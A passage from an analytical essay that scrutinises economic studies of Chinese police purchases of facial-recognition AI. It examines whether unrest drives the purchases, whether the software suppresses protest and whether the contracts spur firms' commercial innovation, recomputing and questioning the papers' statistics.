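However, the exact size of the effect depends on chance, because the method splits the data into parts at random and chooses the weather predictors for each part using the others. A number called a seed determines the split. The published estimate of 0.38 uses seed 1, which gives a larger effect than most of the first 100 seeds. Choosing seed 1 is not suspicious, but the median over those 100 seeds, 0.24, is a better summary. It is also close to the 0.20 found without the weather predictors.

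#### Cameras and staff

The officials also buy cameras, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted the software only for show. One standard deviation more unrest leads to 0.44 standard deviations more high-resolution cameras, or 0.59 when weather is used as an instrument for unrest. Police departments that buy AI also hire fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new staff work at desks, where they can analyse what the software finds, which suggests that the police intend to use it.

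A more recent case from Tibet fits the same pattern. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes a study of police tenders by the advocacy group Tibet Watch, which found that police had deployed drones across Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest. Tenders like these state the purpose of a purchase, which researchers mostly have to infer from the Chinese contract data, but they can't establish that the police would have bought less without the protests.

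### Whether the software reduces unrest

A simple comparison of places with more and less police AI would be misleading. Police buy more where there is unrest, and unrest tends to continue from one quarter to the next, so the software could appear to cause the protests it was meant to stop. Beraja and colleagues therefore ask whether the same protest-friendly weather leads to less unrest where the police already have more AI. They estimate

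unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error.

The AI stock is all the AI the police had bought up to the previous quarter. "Weather" is the unrest predicted by the chosen weather measures. If AI helps the police keep control, β₃ should be negative.

In the baseline, β₂ is 0.918 and β₃ is −0.2265 (standard error 0.1153). Where the AI stock is average, weather that is one standard deviation more favorable to protest adds 0.918 standard deviations of unrest. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same weather adds only 0.691, so the software appears to cut the weather's effect by about a quarter.

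The 95 percent confidence interval for β₃ runs from about −0.45 to almost exactly zero, so the true cut could be anything from nothing to about half. With other controls, the estimate reaches −0.27 and is slightly larger relative to its standard error. The economists also divide unrest by type and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The signs agree, but the estimate for demands is only −0.055 (standard error 0.157), while the estimate for protests is −0.176 (standard error 0.090), which would be a cut of about a third. If the software works, it may work mainly against street gatherings, which cameras could see.

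#### Adding cameras

The effect is larger where police have also bought cameras. For the combined stock of AI and cameras, β₃ is −0.569, with a standard error of 0.228. The economists say this halves the effect of the weather, though the coefficients imply a slightly larger reduction. Cameras alone have no such effect, which suggests that they do little to deter protesters unless software can identify people's faces.

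In the same regression, places with more AI and cameras had *more* unrest at average weather, by 0.246 standard deviations. The estimated effect of the combined stock turns negative only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to protest than average. The most likely reason is that police buy equipment where unrest is growing, which is the problem the weather test was designed to avoid. The test therefore shows only that unrest responds less to the weather where there is more surveillance, not that those prefectures have less unrest over the whole year. For AI without cameras, the difference at average weather is practically zero, at −0.008 standard deviations.

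#### The placebo test

Beraja and colleagues repeat the test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, to check whether people stay calm in prefectures that buy a lot of AI because those prefectures are better governed. For these purchases, β₃ is −0.0441, with a standard error of 0.0299, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that police use of AI causes the effect.

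That conclusion needs the police estimate to differ from the placebo estimate, and it isn't enough that one passes a test of significance and the other fails. The difference is

−0.2265 − (−0.0441) = −0.1824.

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1153² + 0.0299²) = 0.119.

The difference between the two estimates is then about 1.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.13). With the full set of controls, it is 1.7 standard errors from zero. Both figures are below the conventional threshold of about 2, so the estimates don't differ reliably.

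The two estimates are probably not independent, because they use the same prefectures and the same unrest. If their errors are positively correlated, the difference is more precise than this calculation implies. The correlation would have to be about 0.8 for the baseline difference to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A better test would put both kinds of AI into one regression and compare their effects directly.

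The economists also check other explanations. Neither a prefecture's past unrest nor its leader's promotion prospects change how it responds to the weather. Allowing for police hiring leaves the main estimate almost the same, at −0.27. These checks make the result more believable, but the estimate is still barely distinguishable from zero.

### Fewer protests or fewer reports

Censorship makes news reports a questionable measure of unrest in China. Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, which can help the central government monitor local officials. They also found very similar levels of unrest in counts from sources such as Radio Free Asia. Finally, they argue that censorship should affect protests, demands and threats differently, but their results are similar for all three.

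This is a reasonable defence of the link from unrest to purchases, but a weaker defence of the test of whether AI controls unrest. Suppose protest-friendly weather raises the number of protests from 4 to 8 in each of two prefectures. Every protest in the first reaches the news, but censors remove a quarter of the reports in the second, so the count there rises only from 3 to 6. The weather then appears to add 4 protests in the first prefecture and 3 in the second. If the second also has more police AI, the software will wrongly appear in the regression to cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, which is the size of the published result.

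Fixed effects don't solve this, because they remove constant differences between prefectures but not differences in how prefectures respond to the weather. The placebo doesn't either, since a local government tightening control might both buy police AI and censor more without buying anything unusual for its hospitals. Nobody has shown that this happened, but ruling it out would take a count of unrest that local officials can't influence.

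Newer counts show how much censorship can matter. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has collected reports of Chinese dissent since June 2022 from news, civil society groups and social media. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) counts 1,392 events in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier and the sixth consecutive quarter with a year-on-year rise. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. For the third quarter, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the monitor's next issue, gives 948, a fall of 33 percent.

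The fall in Freedom House's count of protests may not mean that surveillance succeeded, because Freedom House thinks censorship caused much of it. In February 2026 the Chinese internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If Freedom House learned of each protest from a single Douyin post, losing half the posts would halve the count even if people protested as often as before.

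The rise before 2026 can't show whether surveillance AI reduces protest either, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it. But it is evidence against any strong claim that the software has made protest rare. The monitor also records far more protests than GDELT did. About a quarter of the events in GDELT were protests, or some 330 a year. The periods and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that the news sources behind *AI-tocracy* missed most protests.

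### Police AI and the other tools of control

The weather varies by chance, but prefectures choose whether to buy surveillance AI. A prefecture that buys it may also recruit informers, arrest organisers or pay off people with grievances, and any of these could make unrest less sensitive to the weather.

Informers are a particular concern because they are central to Chinese policing. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Many are unpaid, so the data on police hiring would miss them. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations. If an area gets software and neighbourhood informers at the same time, the estimated effect of AI includes some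 of the informers' effect. This may not matter much for judging whether the regime gains control, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the regime needs to keep buying AI.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2020) argues that a dictator without good information can't tell committed opponents from everyone else, and so has to keep the whole population content, for example with public services that everyone can use. Digital surveillance would let the dictator identify and arrest the opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu compares Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems and finds that, after adoption, they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

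Because these results don't depend on the weather or on GDELT, they make it more plausible that surveillance helps the state repress people. They also suggest that surveillance may keep places calm through arrests and fear, leaving people worse off than before. But the surveillance systems, like the AI stock, were not placed at random. A county might have bought one as part of a crackdown it had already decided on.

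In theory, more surveillance doesn't always reduce dissent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that doesn't know whether to repress. People expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can deter them from protesting. But when citizens have access to public information, surveillance can also help them coordinate and give them a stronger reason to protest. The weather test estimates an average effect, so it could miss places where surveillance increased dissent.

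### Local calm and the survival of a regime

*AI-tocracy* measures control by local unrest. It does not measure coups or splits among the leaders, either of which can bring down a ruler even when there are no protests. Much of the local unrest may also pose little danger to the Communist Party. 吳 reports that in Freedom House's data for the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of the protests and homeowners led 27 percent. A builder demanding unpaid wages is usually not trying to change the government. If software prevents his protest, the local police chief may benefit more than the ruler.

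Trouble inside the party develops differently from street protest. In late October 2026, Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* reported that the party's Central Committee was expected to ratify recent purges and tighten internal control. Counting protests would not show whether such purges make the leadership safer or more divided. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

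Local systems may also fail against a national movement. Weber explains that cities and provinces bought their systems from different firms, so the systems can't always exchange data. Even within one city, police software often doesn't work with the software of other city services. Pei says some of the division is deliberate, because it lets rival security agencies watch one another. The party is now trying to connect the systems. Two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities, with more than a fifth of the population, already share data within each group.

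The largest recent protests crossed these boundaries. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, and protesters blamed the pandemic lockdown. Some of the biggest crowds gathered in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks, and Weber counts this as a notable failure to prevent a mass gathering.

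Neither case refutes the estimate in *AI-tocracy*, because software that weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter still leaves three-quarters of that effect in place. But the cases limit what the estimate can support. A tool that helps police handle a familiar local dispute may be of little use when people in many cities become angry about the same thing, which is when the regime would need it most.

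### Demand that weakens when the software works

Surveillance software that reduces unrest also removes a reason to buy more software, so purchases could shrink. Suppose, for example, that a city would have 20 protests a quarter without the software. Each working system prevents 2 of them, and the police buy one new system for every 10 protests in the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Systems in use | Protests | Systems bought for the next quarter |
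|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

Purchases fall by a fifth each quarter and eventually stop. They settle above zero if old systems wear out. Let U be the protests without software, b the systems bought per protest, c the protests each system prevents and d the share of systems that wear out each quarter. In the long run,

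purchases per quarter = b × d × U / (d + b × c).

If a tenth of the systems wear out each quarter, the city ends up buying 0.67 systems a quarter, a third of what it bought at first. If each system prevented 4 protests instead of 2, the city would buy only 0.4. Better control leads to fewer sales, so the two effects reported in the first half of *AI-tocracy* work against each other in sustaining innovation.

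This effect is probably small in the actual data, because unrest seems to explain little of what the police buy. If 27 events lead to one more contract, the average of 2.4 events a quarter would account for about 0.09 of the 1.7 contracts the average prefecture signed. That is roughly 5 percent of purchases, or 10 percent with the larger estimate from the weather instrument. These figures cover only the response to local unrest in the previous quarter. A standing fear of unrest, or an order from Beijing to prepare for it, could account for much more, but the fixed effects remove both from the estimate.

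So most of the buying had another cause. Beraja and colleagues note that AI contracts from both the police and other public bodies increased steadily from 2013. Hospitals and schools were not buying AI in response to riots, so cheaper and better software, or a general push to modernise, seems a more likely reason for the growth in both.

Police demand for surveillance AI could continue after unrest falls because new grievances may arise faster than the software can suppress them, as the rising protest counts of 2024 and 2025 suggest. Surveillance could also add to those grievances. Xu finds that after surveillance arrives, security spending rises and public goods decline. A regime might therefore lose the goodwill that used to keep people calm and come to depend on surveillance instead. This could create a feedback loop that sustains demand, though Xu's evidence doesn't establish that these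 changes lead to more protests.

The police also have technical reasons to buy. A city with several incompatible systems can spend money for years on connecting them, and police want new products as they appear. Weber describes how police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot with facial recognition in 2025, as part of a network that includes drones and driverless cars. Firms can also sell to foreign governments. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) find in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home, so a firm could keep selling even if unrest in China subsided.

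Ordinary crime may matter as much as any of these. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how surveillance cameras affect crime. If cameras reduced burglary, officials would have a reason to renew surveillance contracts whether or not anyone had protested. That would also weaken the case that repression drives the innovation, because democracies can buy cameras to catch burglars too.

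## Testing whether surveillance contracts make firms innovate more

Police purchases of surveillance AI can help the wider economy only if the firms do more than fulfil their contracts. Beraja and colleagues test this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* and in the second half of *AI-tocracy*. The two articles share most of their data, so the later one extends the earlier one but is not an independent check on it.

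### Contracts with more and less data

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja and colleagues study 919 firms whose first government contract came from a security agency. For 387 of them that contract was data-rich, and for 532 it was data-scarce. The economists estimate

commercial products to date = firm effect + period effect + β₂(T) + β₁(T) × data-rich + error,

where T is the number of half-years since the first contract. The change in a firm's output after a data-scarce contract is β₂, and β₁ is the extra change if the contract was data-rich. A firm with a data-rich contract therefore gains β₂ + β₁. All the changes are relative to the half-year before the contract.

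| Time since first contract | Gain after a data-scarce contract (β₂) | Extra gain if data-rich (β₁) | Gain after a data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same half-year | 0.868 | 0.314 | 1.182 |
| 1 year | 2.219 | 0.969 | 3.188 |
| 2 years | 4.017 | 0.823 | 4.840 |
| 3 years | 5.811 | 1.861 | 7.672 |

After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones (standard error 0.55, 95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9). The economists report this gain as 20.2 percent of what the firms had produced before the contract.

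Government software also increased, by 5.6 products after a data-scarce contract and by 2.9 more than that after a data-rich one. The economists call the extra 2.9 an increase of 51.9 percent, but by their own figures the firms had averaged 7.8 government products before the contract, and 2.9 is 37 percent of that. The product counts don't depend on this percentage, and they suggest that the extra police work did not displace commercial work.

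Firms produce 7.7 more commercial products after a data-rich contract and 5.8 more, about three-quarters as many, after a data-scarce one. Data-scarce contracts also provide some data, so the difference of 1.9 is the effect of having more data rather than the effect of having any data. The 5.8 may also reflect money, reputation or growth that would have happened anyway. Every firm in this regression won a police contract at some point, so β₂ comes from comparing firms that won at different times. If firms tend to win their first contract just as they are ready to expand, β₂ includes that expansion.

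The timing gives some reason to suspect this. Firms with data-scarce contracts release 0.87 extra commercial products in the same half-year as the contract. A firm would usually need longer than that to train an algorithm on new police footage, build a product and register it, so some of these products were probably already under way. The extra gain from a data-rich contract starts small and is largest at the end, which is more consistent with learning. However, the estimate falls from 0.97 after a year to 0.53 after eighteen months.

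Firms that would win data-rich contracts were not pulling ahead of the others beforehand. Their lead shrank by 0.6 products over the two years before the contract. However, the standard errors on these early differences are about 0.5, so there could still have been a moderate trend in either direction.

Beraja and colleagues also find much the same result after many changes in method, such as counting only new products and major upgrades, using the total number of cameras instead of cameras per person, and dropping agencies whose security role is unclear. They also find an increase in video-based facial recognition, which needs especially large amounts of data because the software has to match many faces against many others.

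### Whether data explain the difference

Beraja and colleagues test several reasons, other than the data itself, why a data-rich contract might be better for a firm.

Data-rich contracts may have gone to firms that were already stronger. The winners were on average two and a half years older than the winners of data-scarce contracts and had already made 27.4 software products, against 21.2. The firm effects remove constant differences in output, but a stronger firm might also grow faster. The estimates hardly change when the economists combine age, capital, rounds of investment and past software into an index and let its effect vary over time.

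A city with many cameras may pay more, offer a richer local market or ask for more demanding work. The economists measure these with the contract's value, the prefecture's output per person, and how much the contract's wording differs from that of non-security contracts. They combine the three measures into a second index, and the result again holds.

Combining contract size and how unusual the task is into one index is a weakness. If large contracts lead to more software and unusual tasks lead to less, the index may appear to have no effect even though contract size matters. Controlling for each separately would be more convincing.

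A prestigious contract could improve a firm's reputation and so attract customers and investors. Beraja and colleagues look at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. The market already knew something about these firms, so a new contract should have done less for their reputation. Data-rich contracts still had a larger effect than data-scarce ones.

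**Political connections.** The result doesn't change much when contracts with Beijing and Shanghai are dropped. Officials there are especially useful to know, and both cities have many cameras. Dropping contracts between a firm and any government in its home province, where its political ties are probably strongest, doesn't change the result much either.

There is also more direct evidence that the data matters. In a 2020 summary of their work, Beraja and colleagues report that more firms bid for data-rich contracts and that they offer lower prices, even compared with their own bids for other contracts. Firms seem to want something from these contracts besides the payment. It could be the data, although a firm might also accept a low price to improve its chances of later work from a big customer.

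Firms with data-rich contracts also go on to make more software for storing, transmitting and managing data, which suggests that they do handle more of it. It also raises the possibility that firms benefit from learning to manage large datasets rather than from the facial data itself. To check, the economists control for how much data-management software each firm had made before its contract, on the assumption that this indicates how much it could benefit from such learning. The commercial gain barely changes, and they conclude that the data or the trained algorithms have an important direct effect. The test is weak, because a firm's earlier products are only a rough guide to how much it learned after the contract.

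The direct effect is still plausible because shops want to distinguish first-time visitors from returning customers, as Yang told Harvard Magazine. But the economists do not observe what data a firm received or how it used them. They also point out that China has a national identity-card system, so police everywhere probably have similar photographs with names attached. If so, data-rich and data-scarce contracts differ mostly in the street video they provide.

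Speakers on a panel published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, as *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022) described other things a firm could gain from police work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that revenue from public contracts was a large part of what drove the eight leading companies. Paul Mozur, a reporter who has covered Chinese surveillance for The New York Times, said that some police forces use the software extremely well and others terribly, and he named Shanghai and Hangzhou as the most advanced. A police force with many cameras may simply be a better customer, one that tests the software properly, complains when it fails and asks for features nobody else has thought of. Beraja and colleagues control for money and tasks, which covers some of this, but they have no measure of how competent the police were.

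Another complication is that the economists attribute the effects of later contracts to the first one. If a data-rich first contract leads to more repeat business than a data-scarce one, some of the 1.9 products come from the firm doing more work for the police.

Triolo also thought companies' rush into facial recognition was "probably over". On future sources of data, he mentioned large hospitals that build their own AI teams and train models on their own data. Outside suppliers can't reuse data that hospitals keep to themselves. So the effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* depends on a buyer that lets a private firm work with its valuable data. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS stressed that the research covers one specific type of AI, and that the links between state and business differ between types.

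#### Conflicting figures on firm size

One robustness test relies on figures that conflict with the rest of the article. Beraja and colleagues repeat their comparison with a different definition of data-rich, counting every security contract as data-rich and every contract from another public body, such as a bank or school, as data-scarce. They find a similar result. They argue that selection is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the firms that win data-rich contracts differ from the others in opposite ways under the two definitions.

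The article's example is capitalisation, the amount of capital in a firm. A footnote gives averages in millions of dollars and cites the main table of firm characteristics, which uses the same unit.

| First contract | Footnote | Main table |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency | 40 | 26.4 |
| Other public body | 13 | 4.1 |
| Security agency, many cameras | 13 | 35.3 |
| Security agency, few cameras | 61 | 19.9 |

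The footnote and the main table both show security agencies choosing richer firms than other public bodies do. They differ on security agencies with many cameras, which choose poorer firms than those with few cameras in the footnote, but richer firms in the table. The main text matches the table, since it describes the winners of data-rich contracts as better capitalised.

The mismatch between the table and the footnote doesn't look like a simple typing error, because each set of numbers is internally consistent. Weighting the table's 35.3 and 19.9 by the number of firms gives 26.4, the average in the table. Weighting the footnote's 13 and 61 the same way gives about 41, close to the footnote's 40. The footnote may therefore come from a different version of the data.

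If the table is right, the argument from opposite selection fails. Firms with security contracts were older and had made more software than firms with other public contracts, and data-rich winners were older and had made more software than data-scarce ones. If stronger firms tend to win contracts, that could therefore bias both comparisons upwards.

The problem is limited, though. Capitalisation varies so much between firms that the gap of 15.4 million dollars between data-rich and data-scarce winners has a standard error of about 16.6 million, so the two groups may not differ in capital at all. The main estimate doesn't depend on the footnote either. The case against selection has to rely on the lack of a trend before the contract and on the controls for firm characteristics.

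### Contracts issued after unrest

A police contract awarded after unrest might help a firm less than an ordinary police contract if it calls for more specialised software. Beraja and colleagues examine this in *AI-tocracy* by following firms after a first government contract that came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter.

Two years after such a contract, a firm has released 10.7 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About 5.1 of them are commercial, 3.5 are for governments, and the rest have no clear customer. The commercial estimate has a standard error of 2.4, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 9.8. The commercial estimate is similar to the first study's two-year gains of 4.0 products for data-scarce contracts and 4.8 for data-rich ones.

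This test compares firms that won contracts with firms that didn't, and the two groups are poorly matched. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* reports that firms that never won a government contract made an average of 14.6 products over the whole period, while the winners had averaged 22.7 before their first contract. The winners were also more than four years older and had over four times as much capital. Triolo was surprised by the size of the list, saying that 8,000 facial-recognition companies "seems like a lot". If many of them barely work on facial recognition, they are a poor guide to what a serious company would have done without a contract. His doubt matters less for the comparison of data-rich and data-scarce contracts, because every firm in that comparison had won a contract.

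To guard against negative weights, Beraja and colleagues also give the comparison firms 1,000 times their usual weight. The commercial estimate rises to 6.0, so negative weights probably don't produce the effect. But this method relies even more on firms that differ from the winners.

The economists also worry that unrest might be more common in lively cities where commercial AI is growing anyway. They therefore replace actual unrest with unrest predicted from the weather, and call a police contract politically motivated if the predicted unrest was above the median. The commercial gain is then 3.7 products, with a standard error of 1.1. This check is useful, but the weather only determines which contracts count as politically motivated, not which firms win them. If the police pick firms that are about to do well, the estimate is still biased.

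#### Comparison with contracts from other public bodies

To deal with that problem, Beraja and colleagues compare firms that won police contracts with firms that won contracts from other public bodies, all in places with recent unrest. Officials had chosen both groups of firms at a tense time. The table below gives the number of extra commercial products two years after a police contract, with standard errors in brackets.

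| Method | Observed unrest | Unrest predicted from weather |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5.482 (2.168) | 3.225 (1.037) |
| Controls for firm and contract size | 1.979 (1.616) | 1.552 (0.636) |
| More weight on the comparison group | 4.521 (1.522) | 2.805 (0.803) |

In the estimates that use observed unrest, controlling for firm size and contract value removes nearly two-thirds of the effect. The remaining effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval −1.2 to 5.1). The estimated increase in government software falls from 2.2 products to −0.1.

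Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that these controls are arguably excessive. A police contract may lead to more software partly because it pays more, and holding the payment constant removes that part of its effect. Suppose a police contract leads to 5 more commercial products than a hospital contract, 3 because it pays more and 2 because of the footage. Controlling for contract value would reduce the estimated difference from 5 to 2.

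The right number for judging whether winning a police contract helps a firm is 5, and the footnote is correct on that question. But the claim about surveillance is that spending on it has an unusual benefit. The relevant number for that claim is 2, because the government could have given the hospital a larger contract instead.

The controls also include the firm's size before the contract, which the contract can't have caused and the comparison should account for. Beraja and colleagues again combine contract value and firm size into one index, so readers can't tell from the published estimates how much of the fall comes from contract value and how much from comparing firms of different sizes.

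With the weather-based definition, the estimated effect with controls is 1.552 products, or about 17 percent of the 9.3 commercial products the average firm had made before its contract. This effect is statistically significant, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.8. The estimate of 1.979 is larger but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The weather-based definition is also preferable because it shows a smaller difference in trends before the contract. With observed unrest and controls, firms that would win police contracts were already gaining on the other firms before the contract, by about 0.9 commercial products over two years. This early gain is only weakly significant, but if it had continued, it would explain nearly half of the 1.979. With the weather-based definition, the early gain is less than 0.2. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the groups did not have different trends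 before the contract, which is more convincing for the weather-based estimates.

The same regression suggests that contracts from hospitals and other public bodies also lead to commercial products. The estimate is about 1.2 products for a firm and contract of average size, compared with about 2.7 for a similar police contract. If these estimates are right, a government could get over 40 percent of the commercial gain from police contracts by buying AI for other public services instead.

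The results are also similar when the economists control for firms' age and earlier output, leave out contracts between firms and their home governments, or drop the province of Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially intense. The main analysis already excludes the almost 40 percent of Xinjiang contracts that the provincial government issued, because it uses only contracts from prefectures.

#### Whether the political motive matters

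Beraja and colleagues then compare police contracts that followed above-median unrest with those that followed below-median unrest. The first group leads to no fewer commercial products than the second, and if anything to slightly more towards the end of the two years. If political control required specialized software, the first group should have led to fewer.

This removes one objection to their theory. But police contracts in calm places also lead firms to produce commercial software, so the benefit does not seem to require unrest or repression. A firm might benefit just as much from a contract to help police find stolen cars.

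The label "politically motivated" is also applied loosely. A few very turbulent prefectures account for much of the unrest, so a prefecture could probably be above the median with only one or two events in a quarter. And if local unrest explains only 5 to 10 percent of police purchases, as the estimates in the first half of *AI-tocracy* imply, the police would have signed most of these contracts anyway. The two groups may therefore contain largely the same kind of contract, which would make their similar effects unsurprising.

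### Exports

Beraja and colleagues use exports as a sign that products are at the technological frontier, because a firm might release many products that nobody outside China would buy. They start with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's bibliography of about 1,300 sources on governments' purchases of surveillance AI, and add press releases and news reports about the Chinese firms. They find 176 export deals.

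Firms with a politically motivated contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won a contract from another public body in an equally tense place. The economists describe this as a tripling and call the effect large because only 1 percent of the firms that won a politically motivated contract exported at all between 2014 and 2021.

These numbers seem incompatible, because if only 1 percent of the winners ever exported, the contract can't have turned more than 1 percent of them into exporters. The likely explanation is that the regression weights each firm by its number of subsidiaries. If one firm in 100 exports and has four subsidiaries, while the others have one each, the exporter makes up 4 of 103 units, or 3.9 percent. The estimate may therefore describe a few large corporate groups rather than a typical contracted firm.

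This result must come from very few firms. Since 1,095 firms won any security contract, 1 percent of those with a politically motivated one is about a dozen at most. The estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so the conclusion could change if one or two large exporters had different histories.

It is also unclear whether export deals reflect innovation. The Carnegie bibliography covers sales to governments, so a deal may mean that a firm found another police force to supply, not that it succeeded commercially. Large firms with police contracts probably attract more press coverage, which makes their deals easier to find. Buyers may also care more about price than quality. Mozur said at CSIS that the exports he had seen were more often simple cameras than facial recognition, and that China's biggest influence abroad so far had been making cameras cheap. Triolo was also wary of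 drawing conclusions about exports from a study of local procurement.

There is better evidence that Chinese facial recognition was at the frontier. Beraja and colleagues cite an American government agency's ranking in which Chinese firms held the top four places for accuracy. But the ranking can't show whether police contracts were the reason.

### Counting and sorting software

Both studies count registered products, so a minor tool counts as much as a major advance, and a firm that registers one system as three modules appears three times as innovative as a firm that registers it as one product. Counting only major releases helps with small updates but doesn't solve either problem.

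Sorting the products by customer introduces further errors. The neural network is 72 percent accurate at classifying software as government, commercial or general, compared with 98 percent at recognising what a product does.

#### Errors at a constant rate

If the network makes the same kinds of mistake before and after a contract, the measured effect will be too small. For example, if a contract leads to 5 more commercial products and the network recognises 70 percent of them, the measured gain is only 3.5.

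But classification errors can create a false effect even if their rate is constant. Suppose a contract leads a firm to make 10 more government products and no more commercial ones. If the network misclassifies one in ten government products as commercial, the firm will appear to have made one more commercial product. Government software does increase after a police contract, so these errors could inflate the estimated effect on commercial software.

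Mislabeling is unlikely to explain the whole result. In the comparison of data-rich and data-scarce contracts, the extra output was 1.9 commercial and 2.9 government products. If all of these were really government software, the network must have mislabeled 39 percent of them as commercial. For the result in *AI-tocracy*, the figure would be 60 percent. Beraja and colleagues report that the network is very accurate for government software and tends not to label doubtful cases as commercial.

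With more plausible error rates, the true effect could be larger than measured. Suppose the network labels 90 percent of government products correctly and the other 10 percent as commercial, and labels 70 percent of commercial products correctly and 5 percent as government. Ignoring general software, the measured gains of 1.9 for commercial products and 2.9 for government products would then correspond to true gains of about 2.2 and 3.1.

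#### Errors that change after a contract

It would be a more serious problem if the contract changed how firms describe their software, because the network classifies software only by its description. A young company might register a "video analysis platform", which the network classifies as general. After winning a police contract, it might hire a sales team and register the next version as a "video analysis platform for retail". The count of commercial software would rise by one, even though the company would have made the same software without the contract. Two such changes per firm would produce the whole effect of data-rich contracts, unless firms with data-scarce contracts made them too.

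Firms might reword descriptions of police software to mention shops, which would look like commercial innovation. They might also describe everything as police software once the police are their main customer, which would hide a real commercial gain. Beraja and colleagues vary the settings of the neural network that classifies products from their descriptions, and *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* accepts only products classified with at least 60 or 70 percent confidence. Neither test would detect the first kind of rewording, because a description that mentions shops could still be classified as commercial with high confidence.

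This problem could affect the split between commercial and government software, but not the gain of 10.7 products in *AI-tocracy*, because the total number of products doesn't depend on the sorting. The economists have published data and code for both articles, so other researchers could investigate. For instance, they could have people label a random sample of products from before and after each firm's contract, without telling them which products came before it.

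#### Reasons to register software

Firms might also register more software without making more of it. Beraja and colleagues note that the Chinese government supports AI with a range of subsidies. If a subsidy or tax break depended on the number of registered products, firms would have a reason to split their software into more products. Neither article reports a test of whether registrations respond to such incentives. *AI in the Office and the Factory* (de Souza, 2025) uses Brazil's software register to study how AI affects employment and wages, but that data doesn't show why Chinese firms register products.

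The results could be biased if winning a police contract gives a firm more incentive to register products. For example, agencies might prefer suppliers with many registered products, so a firm that has just won its first contract might register everything it has in order to win the next. Registrations would then jump immediately after the contract, much as they do in the data. An incentive that is the same for every firm would not bias the results, because the period effects remove it.

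Comparing data-rich with data-scarce contracts offers some protection against bias, since both groups of firms have a police customer to impress. The comparison would still be misleading if places with many cameras also gave their suppliers more generous subsidies, a possibility that Beraja and colleagues mention. They find similar results when they exclude contracts from firms' home provinces, which makes this explanation less likely if local governments mostly subsidise local firms. *AI-tocracy* also allows for separate changes in each province in each quarter. This removes the effect of subsidies that a province gives to all its AI firms, but not of subsidies that a city reserves for companies that supply its police.

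## Testing whether the gains reach other firms and industries

Police contracts could cause the extra software in the contracted firms without increasing the industry's total, if those firms grew at their rivals' expense, as Amber did when it hired Birch's engineers. Rivals are likely to lose out this way in the short run, because experienced computer-vision engineers take years to train. Investors may also see a police contract as a sign of official favour and move their money to the winner. A shopping centre that buys the winner's customer-tracking system won't buy a rival's, and the rival may then cancel its next version.

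When a firm wins a police contract, its rivals may lose customers and engineers to it. Losing customers does less harm to the country, because a customer such as a shopping centre gains from switching if the winner's software is better, and that gain makes up for part of the rival's loss. An engineer who moves to a police project, however, stops doing her previous work.

Contracts can also help other firms, for instance when competitors copy products that sell. Beraja and colleagues add that subsidiaries of the same parent company may learn from each other, and that government purchases may lead firms to collect more private data, which several firms could use.

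### Three tests on firms without contracts

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues look for these effects in facial-recognition firms that never won a contract. They follow the firms for two years after each of three events: unrest in the firm's home prefecture, a politically motivated contract for another firm based there, and such a contract for another subsidiary of the same parent company. The table gives the extra products per firm, with standard errors in brackets.

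| Firms without a contract | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| In places with unrest | 24.0 (10.1) | 1.4 (1.1) | 9.8 (4.7) |
| Near a contracted firm | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| With the same parent as a contracted firm | −0.5 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.4) | 1.4 (0.3) |

The economists find no evidence that other firms lose, and some signs that they gain. They say this suggests that the contracts increase AI innovation overall, perhaps by more than the contracted firms' own gains. I would not rely that heavily on any of the three estimates.

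#### Firms in places with unrest

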